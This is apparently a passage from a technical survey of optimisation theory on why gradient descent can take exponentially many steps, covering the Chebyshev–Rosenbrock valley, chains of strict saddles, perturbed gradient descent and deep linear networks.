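Cartis and colleagues expected steepest descent to behave like this, but thought it would be hard to confirm on a computer, because the method often stagnates in floating-point arithmetic even for n = 2. From about n = 21, the steps along the floor near the start are smaller than the spacing between double-precision numbers just below 1. The computed iterates would stop there, at a loss close to 1, and the run would look stuck in a bad local minimum.

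The general bound and Jarre's bound are both correct, because they concern different targets. *Lower Bounds for Finding Stationary Points I* (Carmon, Duchi and colleagues, 2017) cites a classical result of Nemirovski and Yudin that the worst-case number of evaluations needed to reach a nearly minimal loss grows exponentially with the dimension. That result covers all smooth losses, including those with many bad minima. The Chebyshev–Rosenbrock function shows that, even when the loss has a single stationary point, descent methods can need exponentially more steps to reach one target than the other.

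### What the PL inequality gives here

Puchinin and Stonyakin (2023) point out in *Gradient-Type Method for Optimization Problems with Polyak-Lojasiewicz Condition* that this loss does satisfy the Polyak–Łojasiewicz inequality on every bounded set. Stonyakin, Kuruzov and Polyak (2022) recall in *Stopping Rules for Gradient Methods for Non-Convex Problems with Additive Noise* that any sum of squares satisfies the inequality if the matrix of first derivatives of the terms being squared stays uniformly away from being singular. Here that matrix is triangular after reordering, with the constants ½ and √ρ on the diagonal, so it is never singular.

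The set of points with loss below any given value is bounded, so gradient descent with a small enough step size converges at a linear rate from every start. But at the nearly stationary point the loss is about 1 and the gradient about 1/4ⁿ⁻¹, so the constant μ in the inequality can be at most about ½ · 1/16ⁿ⁻¹, or 7 × 10⁻¹² for n = 10. With L = 20,000, the theorem then guarantees that the loss falls by a factor of 2.7 only after nearly 3 × 10¹⁵ steps. A theorem that guarantees a linear rate can therefore still allow an exponentially long descent if its constants can depend exponentially on the dimension.

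Ma's quantitative strict-saddle condition fails here much as it did on the loss 1 − exp(−‖x‖²/2). The most negative curvature at the nearly stationary point is also of order 1/4ⁿ, so α or β must be exponentially small unless γ is about 2. Either condition gives a polynomial time only if its constants shrink at most polynomially with n, and this loss violates that assumption.

### Longer steps and other starts

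Jarre's theorem applies only if the loss falls along the whole path, not just from one iterate to the next. Cartis and colleagues describe it as a bound on any descent algorithm, which is too broad, because a long step can jump over the walls of the valley. In an extreme example, the starting point differs from the minimum only in x₁, and the gradient there is (−1, 0, …, 0), so one gradient step of size 2 lands exactly on the minimum. For ρ = 400, the loss rises from 1 to more than 1,600 on the way. No one would choose this step size without knowing where the minimum is, since from most other points it would make the iterates diverge.

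Mankau and Schuricht (2019), in *A nonsmooth nonconvex descent algorithm*, observed such jumps in practice. Their method chooses a direction using gradients from a ball around the current point. They tested it with ρ = 1, which makes the walls much lower than in Jarre's theorem. With a ball of radius 0.5 and a start close to the usual point, a variant that also uses second derivatives needed 4,109 iterations for n = 8 and 31,600 for n = 10 to reduce the loss to about 10⁻¹⁵. With a radius of 15, the same variant needed 19 iterations for n = 10, because it skipped most of the oscillations. Mankau and Schuricht had to tune the parameters carefully to make their method follow the valley at all, and they advise against using this function to compare the speed of algorithms.

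Other methods seem to follow much of the valley. Gurbuzbalaban and Overton ran BFGS, which estimates the second derivatives from successive gradients, on the version with ρ = 1. From the usual starting point, reducing the loss below 10⁻¹⁵ took about 6,700 iterations for n = 8 and nearly 50,000 for n = 10. They also report Nesterov's observation that Newton's method typically takes a number of iterations exponential in n.

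The chosen start is a more serious limitation, because training normally begins at a random point. The slow starts do fill a whole region, which includes every point with x₁ below 0 and loss at most 1, again with ρ = 400. To reach a loss below 0.015 from any of these points, x₁ must still make a high sweep from 0 to 0.755, and the counting argument then gives at least 34 segments for n = 10, with the same exponential growth. But a random point is unlikely to lie in this region. For n = 10, a point drawn uniformly from the cube [−1, 1]¹⁰ has an average loss of about 2,900. This is higher than the ridge between the usual start and the minimum, so a descent path from there can cross ridges before it settles in the valley.

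The length of the remaining descent depends on where the path joins the floor. If it joins at x₁ = 0.9, for example, xₙ still has to make about 14% of its 2ⁿ⁻¹ crossings. To avoid an exponential number of crossings, the path would have to join the floor exponentially close to the minimum. This suggests that quick convergence from a random start is unlikely for large n, but the argument is heuristic, and Jarre's theorem does not settle the question.

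The experiments with random starts support the same conclusion, though they use a different loss. Nesterov also introduced a version with the absolute values of the vᵢ instead of their squares, which has the same valley with a sharp crease along the floor. When Gurbuzbalaban and Overton ran BFGS on this version from random starts, it reached the minimum in all seven runs they plot for n = 2, and usually came close for n = 3. For n = 4 it typically broke down far from the minimum, at a point very close to the valley floor. They suspect rounding errors, and think the method might well have continued in exact arithmetic.

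## A chain of saddle points, and what adding noise changes

Jarre's bound on the Chebyshev–Rosenbrock valley concerns chosen starts. For random starts, Lee, Simchowitz and colleagues proved a general theorem about saddles in *Gradient Descent Converges to Minimizers* (2016). If the start is drawn from any distribution with a density, such as a Gaussian or a uniform distribution on a cube, gradient descent with a constant step size η below 1/L converges to any given strict saddle with probability zero. As before, L limits how fast the gradient can change. If all saddles are strict and isolated and the iterates converge, they converge with probability one to a local minimum, which is a global minimum when the loss has no bad local minima.

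### Why almost every start avoids a saddle

Lee and colleagues illustrate the idea with a loss of two parameters. After adding ¼ to make its minimum 0, it is

f(x, y) = ½x² + ¼(y² − 1)².

The global minima are (0, 1) and (0, −1), and the origin is a strict saddle. Each step of gradient descent multiplies x by 1 − η and y by 1 + η − ηy². If y starts at exactly 0, it stays 0, and the iterates converge to the saddle along the x-axis. From any other start near the axis, y grows in magnitude until the iterates approach one of the minima. The axis has zero area, so a random starting point is off it with probability one.

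Near any strict saddle, a gradient step shrinks the distance to the saddle along directions of positive curvature and stretches it along directions of negative curvature. By the stable manifold theorem, the points from which the iterates stay close to the saddle forever lie on a surface with fewer than d dimensions, which has zero volume. A more distant starting point converges to the saddle only if one of its iterates lands on this surface. For η < 1/L the gradient step is an invertible map with a differentiable inverse, so the set of starting points that land on the surface after exactly k steps also has zero volume. The union of these sets over k = 0, 1, 2, … contains every starting point that converges to the saddle, and it still has zero volume.

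Later theorems need fewer assumptions. The argument above handles only countably many saddles, but in many models symmetries make the saddles form continuous families. Panageas and Piliouras removed the countability restriction in *Gradient Descent Only Converges to Minimizers* (2016). Musat and Boumal (2025), in *Gradient descent avoids strict saddles with a simple line-search method too*, showed that the result holds for almost every constant step size, however large, and for a line search, which tries out step sizes at each iteration. *Randomized coordinate gradient descent almost surely escapes strict saddle points* (2025) covers a method that updates one randomly chosen coordinate at a time.

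None of these theorems bounds the number of steps. The survey *Nonconvex Optimization Meets Low-Rank Matrix Factorization* (2018) states that "almost-sure convergence does not imply fast convergence", and the two-parameter example shows why. With η = 0.1, y needs about 67 steps to grow from 0.001 to 0.5, and each tenfold reduction in the starting value adds about 24 steps. So for any number T, gradient descent takes more than T steps when it starts within some strip around the x-axis. The theorem rules out starting on the axis itself, but not in the rest of the strip, which has positive area.

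Still, a single saddle rarely causes a long delay. If the start is uniform on the square [−1, 1]², it lies within 10⁻ᵏ of the axis with probability 10⁻ᵏ, and the delay grows only in proportion to k. *Gradient Descent Can Take Exponential Time to Escape Saddle Points* (Du, Lee and colleagues, 2017) gives two examples where escaping a single saddle takes exponentially long, but both use contrived starts. In one, the start lies in an exponentially thin band around the axis. In the other, it lies exponentially far away, on a long slope that shrinks y towards zero before the run reaches the saddle.

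A small neural network behaves more like the typical case. *Gradient Descent on Two ReLU Neurons* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) studies two neurons trained to imitate two fixed ones on Gaussian inputs. (A ReLU neuron outputs max(w·x, 0) for an input x and weights w.) If the fixed neurons' weight vectors are at most 90 degrees apart, every stationary point at which both trained neurons have nonzero weights is a global minimum or a strict saddle. When the trained neurons start with small weights, both first turn towards the direction halfway between their targets, which brings them near a saddle, and then separate. For a suitably structured start, Li and colleagues prove that gradient flow escapes the saddle in time that grows only like log d.

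### Two saddles in a row

The main construction of Du and colleagues uses an ordinary random start and lets each saddle do the squeezing for the next one. Its basic form has two parameters and two positive constants L > γ. The loss is

- ½(−γx₁² + Lx₂²) near the first saddle, at (0, 0);
- ½(L(x₁ − 2)² − γx₂²) near the second saddle, at (2, 0), once x₁ has reached 1;
- ½(L(x₁ − 2)² + L(x₂ − 2)²) near the minimum, at (2, 2), once x₂ has also reached 1.

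The original omits the factor ½. Including it makes the curvatures exactly −γ and L, and doubles the corresponding step size. The loss jumps where the pieces meet, but this can be repaired later.

Suppose both coordinates start at the same small distance a from zero. At the first saddle, each step multiplies x₁ by 1 + ηγ and x₂ by 1 − ηL. For small η, x₁ reaches 1 after

s₁ ≈ log(1/a)/(ηγ)

steps. Over the same period x₂ shrinks to about a·exp(−ηLs₁). At the second saddle, x₂ has to grow from this value to 1 at the rate ηγ, which takes

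s₂ ≈ [log(1/a) + ηLs₁]/(ηγ) = s₁ + (L/γ)s₁ = ((L + γ)/γ)·s₁

steps. The second escape takes (L + γ)/γ times as long as the first, because x₂ must first undo all the shrinking that happened while x₁ was escaping. The formula is exact for gradient flow, and with a finite step size the factor is larger.

If the two coordinates start at different distances, the second escape alone may take only L/γ times as long as the first. The total time from the start to the second escape is still at least (L + γ)/γ times as long as the first escape, and the proof uses this total.

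Escaping a third saddle, with a third coordinate that shrinks during both earlier escapes, takes s₃ ≈ s₁ + (L/γ)(s₁ + s₂) steps. By the formula for s₂, this equals ((L + γ)/γ)·s₂, so the delay grows by the same factor as before.

### From two saddles to d

With d parameters, the saddles are (0, …, 0), (c, 0, …, 0), (c, c, 0, …, 0) and so on, and the chain ends at a minimum, (c, …, c). The curvature along x₂ is L until x₁ has escaped, then becomes −γ, and the same pattern holds for each later coordinate. The coordinates therefore must escape in order, and the last one shrinks during all the earlier escapes.

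Du and colleagues make the loss smooth by letting each saddle region extend to a distance τ and joining it to the next region with polynomials between τ and 2τ. The slope along the escaping coordinate is steep throughout this joining region, so the region has no stationary points and gradient descent crosses it quickly. The minimum is at c = 4τ.

So far the loss is defined only for positive coordinates, and its saddles lie on the edge of that domain. Mirroring it in every coordinate gives 2ᵈ copies and moves the saddles into the interior. Each copy has a minimum at a point (±c, …, ±c), and the signs of the starting coordinates determine which minimum a run heads for. There are 2ᵈ − 1 saddles in all, and any one run passes d of them. Finally, an extension theorem of Whitney extends the loss smoothly to the whole space.

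The resulting theorem compares plain gradient descent with perturbed gradient descent, which adds a small random kick when the gradient is small:

For every d, there is a loss on d parameters for which the following holds. The loss's values, and the rates at which its gradient and Hessian change, have bounds that are at most polynomial in d. If the starting point is drawn uniformly from the cube [−1, 1]ᵈ, then with probability one, gradient descent stays at least a constant distance from every local minimum for a number of steps exponential in d. On the same loss, with a start drawn the same way, perturbed gradient descent comes within ε of a local minimum in a number of steps polynomial in d and 1/ε, with probability at least 1 − exp(−d).

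The proof takes L = τ = e ≈ 2.718 and γ = 1. It shows that, for any step size η up to 1/L, the last coordinate has not left its saddle region after ((L + γ)/γ)ᵈ⁻¹ steps. For d = 10 this is (1 + e)⁹, or about 136,000 steps. The proof drops a factor of 1/(ηγ), and restoring it gives about 740,000 steps for η = 1/(2L). For d = 50 the bound is about 9 × 10²⁷ steps even without this factor.

This is compatible with the theorem of Lee and colleagues, because gradient descent still converges to a minimum with probability one, although it takes an exponential number of steps. The cause differs from that in the Chebyshev–Rosenbrock valley, where the slope was exponentially small in a region that every slow run had to cross. At every saddle here, the curvature in the escape direction is −1, which is more than a third of the largest positive curvature there and does not weaken as d grows. Gradient descent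 is slow because it arrives near each saddle at an untypical point, from which escape takes much longer than it would from a typical point nearby.

Du and colleagues ran both algorithms on the construction with d = 5 and d = 10, for several values of L and with η = 1/(2L) in the units used here. Perturbed gradient descent was faster in every experiment. Under plain gradient descent, the loss plateaued at each saddle, and each plateau was longer than the one before by a roughly fixed factor, which grew with (L + γ)/γ. Under perturbed gradient descent, the plateaus were all about the same length.

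### How far the example reaches

By symmetry, all 2ᵈ constructed minima have the same loss, so the constructed region contains no bad local minimum, and all its saddles are strict. Outside this region, Whitney's extension may introduce other stationary points, possibly including bad minima. Neither algorithm leaves the region, so these points don't affect the time bounds, but no theorem rules out bad minima or non-strict saddles for this loss on the whole space.

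The minima also lie well outside the starting cube, with coordinates of ±4e, or about ±10.9. Du and colleagues say this is common in practice, because a Gaussian start in high dimension lands in a thin shell and the trained parameters often lie elsewhere. By shifting and rescaling the loss, they extend the theorem to any starting distribution that puts most of its probability in some cube, including Gaussians. They leave open whether gradient descent can be this slow when a minimum lies inside the starting region, but they expect a similar construction to work.

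A more basic limitation is that the loss was constructed only to make gradient descent slow. The theorem shows that a random start, strict saddles and smoothness are not enough to guarantee a polynomial time bound, but it does not establish that ordinary training involves long chains of saddles in which each escape shrinks the coordinates needed for later escapes.

Zuo (2020), in *A Realistic Example in 2 Dimension that Gradient Descent Takes Exponential Time*, builds such a chain with only two parameters. Square blocks form a staircase with a saddle at the centre of each, and the escape direction alternates between right and up. The last block contains the minimum. With n saddles and L ≥ 2γ, gradient descent needs on the order of (L/γ)ⁿ steps. The factor is L/γ instead of (L + γ)/γ because each coordinate moves well away from its old centre line when it escapes, so only the block just before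 its next escape pulls it towards the new centre line.

Zuo's version also has weaknesses. Gradient descent must start in roughly the middle 14% of the first block's width, and extending the loss to the whole plane may again add stationary points. The loss lacks second derivatives where its pieces join, so the theorems of Lee and colleagues do not cover it.

In Zuo's experiments with nine saddles, plain gradient descent eventually stopped permanently at a saddle. With the step size used there, the distance to the centre line halves at each step, and after about 50 steps it is so small that rounding removes it. The computed point then lies exactly on the line, where the slope in the escape direction is zero. With Gaussian noise added to each step, the run reached the minimum quickly.

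The same would happen in the chain of Du and colleagues with d = 10 and L = e, but later, because floating-point numbers are much more closely spaced near zero. A coordinate that halves at each step drops below the smallest positive double-precision number after about 1,100 steps and then cannot grow again. A computer would therefore never complete the run of 740,000 or more steps that the theorem describes.

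### Perturbed gradient descent

Jin, Ge and colleagues (2017), in *How to Escape Saddle Points Efficiently*, analyse the following algorithm:

```
repeat
    if ‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ g and the last kick was more than t steps ago:
        save x
        x ← x + a random point from the ball of radius r around 0
    if the last kick was exactly t steps ago
       and the loss is not at least Δ lower than at the saved point:
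        return the saved point
    x ← x − η∇f(x)
```

Most steps are ordinary gradient steps. When the gradient is small, the algorithm adds random noise to the current point and takes t more gradient steps. If the loss drops, the point was near a saddle and the run continues. If it does not, the algorithm stops and returns the point from before the noise was added.

The guarantee concerns approximate second-order stationary points. Suppose the Hessian is also Lipschitz, meaning that it changes by at most M‖x − y‖ between any two points x and y. Then x is an approximate second-order stationary point with accuracy ε if

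‖∇f(x)‖ ≤ ε and the smallest eigenvalue of the Hessian at x is at least −√(Mε).

The first condition alone describes the approximate stationary points that plain gradient descent finds. The second excludes saddles with clearly negative curvature. Jin and colleagues prove that, with suitable settings and probability at least 1 − δ, the algorithm returns such a point after a number of steps of order

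(Lf(x₀)/ε²)·log⁴(dLf(x₀)/(ε²δ)).

Apart from the logarithm, this is the same order as the general bound for reaching a small gradient. The dimension d enters only through the logarithm, whereas in an earlier analysis of noisy gradient descent the bound on the number of steps grew at least as fast as d⁴.

The two bounds match because of how the waiting time t and the required drop Δ are set. Up to logarithmic factors, t is L/√(Mε) steps and Δ is √(ε³/M), so the average decrease per step is Δ/t = ε²/L. This is the same as for ordinary steps with a gradient of length ε, so the run is again limited to about Lf(x₀)/ε² steps.

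A kick near a saddle almost always succeeds. If two points in the kick's ball differ only along the direction of most negative curvature, the gap between them grows exponentially as gradient descent runs from both, so they cannot both stay near the saddle for t steps. Jin and colleagues deduce that, along any line in this direction, the points that remain stuck fill an interval no longer than δr/√d. The stuck region is therefore shaped like a thin, possibly bent pancake. It has to be this thin because in high dimension a random point in a ball of radius r typically lies only about r/√d from any given plane through the centre. With this thickness, the region takes up less than a fraction δ of the ball.

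### Why the delays stop compounding

In the chain of Du and colleagues, a kick moves every coordinate to a typical distance of about r/√d from its resting value. The coordinates that escape later shrink while the current one escapes, but a new kick at the next saddle returns them to about that distance. The escaping coordinate therefore starts from about r/√d at each saddle, however long the earlier escapes took.

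For d = 10, L = e, γ = 1, η = 1/(2L) and the radius r = e/100 used in the experiments, escaping a saddle after a typical kick takes about 35 steps. Passing all ten saddles therefore takes a few hundred steps instead of at least 740,000. A single kick at the start of training would not produce this speedup, because a random start already has the same effect as that kick.

The kick can be far smaller. Ma, Liang and Fattahi (2025), in *Implicit Regularization of Infinitesimally-perturbed Gradient Descent Toward Low-dimensional Solutions*, prove that after a kick of any radius r > 0, gradient descent escapes a strict saddle in a number of steps that grows only like a power of the logarithm of 1/r. In the chain above, r = 10⁻¹⁵ would raise the time per saddle from about 35 steps to about 220. Ma and colleagues also found that in a matrix recovery problem with more parameters than necessary, ordinary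 perturbed gradient descent drifted towards solutions of too high a rank, while tiny kicks avoided this.

In their experiments, a radius of 10⁻¹⁵, close to the rounding error of double precision, was enough. They suggest that gradient descent on a real computer already behaves like this algorithm. Zuo's runs are a counterexample, since rounding moved the iterates exactly onto the line where they got stuck. Rounding errors can replace kicks only if they have a component in the escape direction, and they may have none if the loss's saddles line up with the coordinate axes.

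Jin and colleagues (2019) show that a version of the method that uses stochastic gradients needs about 1/ε⁴ steps instead of 1/ε², up to logarithmic factors, if the stochastic gradients are themselves Lipschitz. *Efficiently Escaping Saddle Points under Generalized Smoothness via Self-Bounding Regularity* (2025) replaces the global Lipschitz constants with constants that depend on the loss at the starting point. This matters for polynomials of degree four, such as matrix factorisation losses, whose gradients have no global Lipschitz constant.

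### From a landscape theorem to a polynomial time

An approximate second-order stationary point can have a high loss. To extend the bound to the time needed to reach a global minimum, Jin and colleagues use the same kind of quantitative strict-saddle condition as Ma, with thresholds α for the slope, β for the negative curvature and ζ for the distance to a local minimum.

Suppose perturbed gradient descent is run with accuracy ε slightly below both α and β²/M. At the point it returns, the gradient is shorter than α and the Hessian eigenvalues are at least −√(Mε), which is above −β. The condition then implies that the point is within distance ζ of a local minimum.

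If the landscape theorem holds, this local minimum is global, and by the descent lemma the loss at the returned point is at most Lζ²/2. Up to logarithmic factors, the number of steps is Lf(x₀) times the larger of 1/α² and M²/β⁴. This number is polynomial in d if L, M, f(x₀), 1/α and 1/β are. If the loss is also strongly curved around its minima, or satisfies a weaker condition of this kind, plain gradient descent converges from the returned point at a linear rate.

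Jin and colleagues work this out for the loss ½‖UUᵀ − A‖², where A is a known d × d matrix of rank r and U has r columns. If σ is the smallest nonzero singular value of A, the condition holds with α = σ^(3/2)/24, β = σ/3 and ζ = √σ/3, and every local minimum is global. Let κ be the ratio of the largest singular value to σ. The algorithm can start at U = 0, a saddle where plain gradient descent would never move. It gets close to a global minimum in about rκ⁴ steps, up to logarithmic factors, and then needs about κ·log(σ/ε) more to come within ε. They suspect that the fourth power of κ comes from the generality of the method and that a finer analysis would lower it.

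The argument gives no useful bound when α or β is extremely small, as on the Chebyshev–Rosenbrock loss. With n = 20 and ε = 0.001, perturbed gradient descent could return the nearly stationary point next to the usual start and still satisfy its guarantee. The guarantee also allows it to return a flat saddle, which can delay gradient flow for much longer than a strict one. Rawal and DeWeese (2026), in *A Theory of Saddle Escape in Deep Nonlinear Networks*, find that if the first r ≥ 3 layers of a network start at a small scale s, the first escape takes a time proportional to s^−(r−2), compared with log(1/s) for r = 2.

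### Noise at every step

Practical training rarely uses separate kicks, but its gradients are noisy because each step uses only a small batch of the data. Azizian, Iutzeler and colleagues (2025), in *The Global Convergence Time of Stochastic Gradient Descent in Non-Convex Landscapes*, estimate how long this noise takes to bring a run to a global minimum. For a start x and a small constant step size η, the average number of steps to come within a fixed distance of a global minimum is roughly

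exp(E(x)/η),

where E(x) depends on the loss and the noise. The theorem assumes that the loss and the length of its gradient grow without bound far from the origin, that the gradient is Lipschitz, that the stationary points form finitely many connected pieces, and that the noise acts in every direction without having heavy tails.

E(x) measures the climbs that the noise must produce. With Gaussian noise of variance σ² in each coordinate, a climb from one stationary point to another counts as twice the rise in loss divided by σ², and a descent counts as zero. In the one-dimensional example with two wells, the bad well is only 0.00005 deep, so leaving it counts as 0.0001/σ².

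When there are several bad wells, the average time depends on the one that takes longest to escape among those a run is likely enough to fall into, even if that well is not on the direct route. Azizian and colleagues tested this on a function of two variables with three minima, using 500 runs for each step size η. The logarithm of the average time grew almost linearly with 1/η, with a slope close to the predicted one.

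They prove that E(x) is zero for every start x exactly when the loss has no bad local minima. A chain of saddles adds nothing to the exponent, however long it is, because there is always a way down from a saddle. So with noise and the other assumptions, for a given loss without bad local minima and any c > 0, the average time is at most exp(c/η) once η is small enough. If the loss has a bad local minimum, this bound fails for some starts and some c.

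The bound is still far from polynomial, since a time of exp(1/√η) would satisfy it. It also applies to a fixed loss as η shrinks, so it does not limit how the time grows with the dimension d. The quadratic (x² + μy²)/2 has E = 0 for every μ > 0, but for small η the time to bring y close to 0 is proportional to 1/(ημ). If μ shrinks like exp(−d) across a family of such losses, this time grows exponentially in d.

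The assumption about the noise is also hard to satisfy for large models. The noise from small batches is a combination of the gradients on individual examples, so if a model has more parameters than training examples, the noise has no component in some directions. Du and colleagues expect that stochastic gradient descent can still take exponential time to escape saddles in the worst case when this happens.

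## Deep linear networks, where the starting point and the width decide the speed

Du and colleagues built their chain of saddles to make gradient descent slow, but training deep linear networks, a standard model in deep learning theory, can also take a number of steps exponential in the number of layers. With a different starting point or wider layers, training these networks is about as fast as ordinary linear regression.

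A deep linear network turns an input vector x into the output

Wₖ···W₂W₁x,

where the weight matrices W₁, …, Wₖ are the parameters and k is the depth. The lengths of the intermediate vectors are the widths of the hidden layers. An ordinary neural network also applies a nonlinear function, such as ReLU, between the multiplications. If the columns of X are the training inputs and the columns of Y are their targets, the squared loss is

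½‖Wₖ···W₁X − Y‖²,

where ‖·‖² is the sum of the squares of a matrix's entries.

Sun and colleagues remark that practitioners rarely use deep linear networks, because they can represent only what a linear model can. The same limitation makes them useful for theory, since the loss is convex when k = 1 and any difficulty that appears at larger k comes from multiplying the parameters together.

### Local minima and flat saddles

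Baldi and Hornik proved in 1989 that for k = 2, under some conditions on the data, every local minimum is global. They conjectured the same for deeper networks. Kawaguchi (2016), in *Deep Learning without Poor Local Minima*, proved it for the squared loss with any depth and any widths. The proof assumes that there are at least as many inputs as outputs, that XXᵀ and XYᵀ have full rank, and that a matrix computed from the data has distinct eigenvalues. Noisy data with enough examples nearly always meet the rank and eigenvalue conditions.

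Laurent and von Brecht (2017), in *Deep Linear Networks with Arbitrary Loss*, prove that every local minimum is global for any convex differentiable loss on the outputs, with no conditions on the data. Every hidden layer must be at least as wide as the narrower of the input and the output. Their proof writes the loss as f(A), where A is the product of the weight matrices W₁, …, Wₖ. Suppose there are at least as many outputs as inputs (the other case is symmetric). If the product of the first k − 1 matrices sends no nonzero vector to zero, the gradient with respect to Wₖ is zero only if ∇f(A) = 0, and A then minimises f because f is convex. Otherwise, some small changes to the later matrices leave A unchanged. Starting from a local minimum, these changes lead to other local minima, and comparing their stationarity conditions again gives ∇f(A) = 0. Kawaguchi and Kaelbling used the same idea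 for the exponential neuron.

Kawaguchi proved that all saddles are strict at depth k = 2, but that flat saddles exist at every depth k ≥ 3. The simplest is the point where all weights are zero. Changing the weights there by a small amount s changes their product only by an amount of order sᵏ, so the Hessian is zero for k ≥ 3.

Achour, Malgouyres and Gerchinovitz (2024) worked out exactly which saddles are flat under Kawaguchi's assumptions in *The Loss Landscape of Deep Linear Neural Networks*. Let r be the rank of the product Wₖ···W₁ at a saddle. This product is always the best linear fit projected onto r of the principal directions of the fitted outputs. If these are not the r most important directions, the saddle is strict. If they are, and the widths would allow a higher rank, the saddle can be either strict or flat. To tell which, we can arrange the k weight matrices in a ring, with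 the data matrix XYᵀ between W₁ and Wₖ. Removing any two weight matrices cuts the ring into two blocks. The saddle is flat exactly when at least one block's product has rank r, whichever two are removed. This always holds if three of the weight matrices have rank r.

Achour and colleagues also trained a network of depth 5 from points near both types of saddle, about 10% of the saddle's norm away. They used Adam, a variant of gradient descent that adapts its step sizes. Runs that started near strict saddles escaped quickly, while runs that started near flat saddles often stayed on a plateau for many passes through the data.

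### One weight per layer

Shamir (2018), in *Exponential Convergence Time of Gradient Descent for One-Dimensional Deep Linear Neural Networks*, studied the smallest case, in which every layer has width one. For a single input of 1 with target −1, the loss is

F(w) = ½(P + 1)², where P = w₁w₂···wₖ.

The slope in wⱼ is P + 1 times the product of the other weights. At a stationary point, either P = −1, which is a global minimum, or at least two weights are zero. In the second case, small changes to the weights can give P either sign, and making it slightly negative lowers the loss, so these points are saddles and the loss has no bad local minimum. A saddle is strict if exactly two weights are zero and flat if three or more are.

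Adding up the squared slopes gives

½‖∇F‖² = K·F, where K = Σⱼ Πᵢ≠ⱼ wᵢ².

This is the PL inequality with a factor K that depends on the current weights instead of a fixed constant, and under gradient flow dF/dt = −2KF. If all weights are 1 or −1, then K = k, so a deeper network has a steeper loss. But K is a sum of k products, each of k − 1 squared weights, so it becomes extremely small if many of the weights are well below 1 in absolute value.

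That happens with the usual random start. Xavier initialisation draws the entries of each weight matrix with mean zero and variance one over the width, so that on average a layer preserves the squared length of its input. At width one, each weight can then be drawn from a standard Gaussian. The logarithm of its absolute value has mean −0.635, so the product of k such weights typically has size exp(−0.635k), or about 0.53ᵏ. For k = 50 this is 1.6 × 10⁻¹⁴, and individual starts commonly differ from it by a factor of up to about 2,600 in either direction. The mean of P² is still exactly 1, because rare starts have enormous products.

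The slopes are equally small. For k = 50, the slope with respect to a weight of ordinary size is about 3 × 10⁻¹⁴. The smallest weight has the steepest slope, so it moves first. Gradient flow typically needs roughly tens of billions of units of time to leave the plateau at F ≈ ½, or a few trillion steps of size 0.01.

Shamir's first theorem makes this rigorous. It assumes that the starting weights are independent, with mean zero and variance one, and drawn from a Gaussian, uniform or similar distribution. Then, with probability at least 1 − exp(−ck), gradient descent with any step size up to exp(ck) needs at least exp(ck) steps to get within a fixed error of the minimum. Here c stands for small positive constants that do not depend on k. The theorem also covers other losses of the product, such as the logistic loss.

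The proof has to show that the slopes stay small after training begins. With high probability, for some constant C, every product of k − 1 starting weights is at most exp(−2Ck) and no weight is smaller in absolute value than exp(−Ck). Inside a ball of radius about exp(−Ck)/√k around the starting point, the products of k − 1 weights at most double. A step with step size η inside this ball therefore covers a distance of order η√k·exp(−2Ck) at most, so even with η = exp(Ck/2), gradient descent needs exponentially many steps to leave the ball. Everywhere in the ball, P is close to zero and the loss is close to ½.

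### Weights that start near one

Starting every weight near 1, so that P is also near 1, is one way to try to avoid the vanishing product, but Shamir's second theorem shows that gradient descent still needs exponentially many steps when the target is −1. This initialisation imitates residual networks, whose layers compute small corrections to their inputs. The theorem assumes that the weights start within k⁻ᶜ of 1 for some c > 0, that their product lies between two positive constants, and that the step size is below a constant.

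The cause is easiest to see when all weights start at exactly 1. They then stay equal, and under gradient flow their common value w obeys dw/dt = −(wᵏ + 1)wᵏ⁻¹. The time w takes to fall from 1 to ½ is about 2ᵏ⁻²/(k − 2), or 6 × 10¹² for k = 50. After that, w continues towards 0, a flat saddle, and the run never reaches a minimum. If the weights start slightly different, the smallest eventually crosses zero and makes P negative. All the weights then grow in size until P = −1. Shamir's plot of a run with seven weights shows this sequence, with a long flat stretch in the middle.

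We can also bound the delay from above for gradient flow. All the squares wⱼ² change at the same rate, −2P(P + 1), so the differences between them stay constant. Let wₘ be the weight that starts with the smallest size. Every other wᵢ² then always stays at or above its starting lead over wₘ², which is gᵢ = wᵢ(0)² − wₘ(0)². Hence K is never below the product G of all the gᵢ, and

F(t) ≤ exp(−2Gt)·F(0).

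If the sizes of any two starting weights differ by at least k⁻ᶜ, each gᵢ is at least k⁻²ᶜ, and 1/G is at most exp(2c(k − 1)·log k), so the delay is at most exponential in k, apart from the logarithm in the exponent. Shamir proves a bound of this form for gradient descent when the starting weights are bounded and have such gaps, their product is above −1, and the step size is k to some negative power. The number of steps to reach error ε is then at most exp(k), with logarithmic factors in the exponent, times the larger of 1 and log(1/ε). The exponential lower bounds are therefore nearly tight.

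### Matrices instead of single weights

Shamir's theorems cover only width one, so he ran experiments with 25 × 25 matrices and the loss ½‖W₁···Wₖ + I‖², whose target is minus the identity matrix I. He did 50 runs with step size 0.001 for each depth from 2 to 8 and each kind of starting point. A run ended when the loss fell below 0.1 or after a billion steps.

The number of steps grew roughly exponentially with depth, both with Xavier starts and when each matrix started as the identity plus Gaussian noise of variance 1/(25k)² per entry. With the larger variance 1/(25k), Shamir saw no exponential growth. Experiments with other losses suggested that exponential growth is possible but not especially common.

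Shamir's explanation is that a single number can change from positive to negative only by passing through zero, while a matrix can go around the zero matrix. But in the 25 dimensions of this experiment, −I has determinant −1, and a product near I has a positive determinant. A continuous path between them must pass through a matrix with determinant zero, where at least one singular value is zero. The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches space along its principal directions. The others can stay large at that point, which is impossible in width one because there is only one singular value.

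### The targets that identity starts can learn

In *Gradient descent with identity initialization efficiently learns positive definite linear transformations*, Bartlett, Helmbold and Long (2018) started every layer at the identity. They assumed that the weight matrices are square and that the input coordinates are uncorrelated and have unit variance. The loss is then ½‖Wₖ···W₁ − Φ‖², where Φ is the target matrix.

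If the network has enough layers, gradient descent is fast for two kinds of target Φ. If Φ is close enough to the identity that the starting loss is below a certain constant, the number of steps is polynomial in the depth and the matrix dimension d, and proportional to log(1/ε). If Φ is symmetric with positive eigenvalues, the number of steps is polynomial in the depth, the condition number of Φ and log(d/ε).

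Bartlett and colleagues prove that if Φ is symmetric with a negative eigenvalue −λ, the loss never falls below λ²/2. This holds for every even depth, and for odd depths if the algorithm also keeps each layer close to the identity. It happens because all layers remain equal to each other and share the eigenvectors of Φ. Along each eigenvector, training is a width-one problem with k equal weights v and the eigenvalue of Φ as its target. For even k, the product vᵏ cannot be negative, so it is always at least λ away from −λ.

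In Shamir's experiment, the target −I has 25 eigenvalues of −1, so a network of even depth that started exactly at the identity would never bring the loss below 12.5. Random noise in the start breaks this symmetry, but Bartlett and colleagues point out that gradient descent from a start very close to the identity must still converge very slowly, because each iterate depends continuously on the start. This fits the slow runs with the smaller variance.

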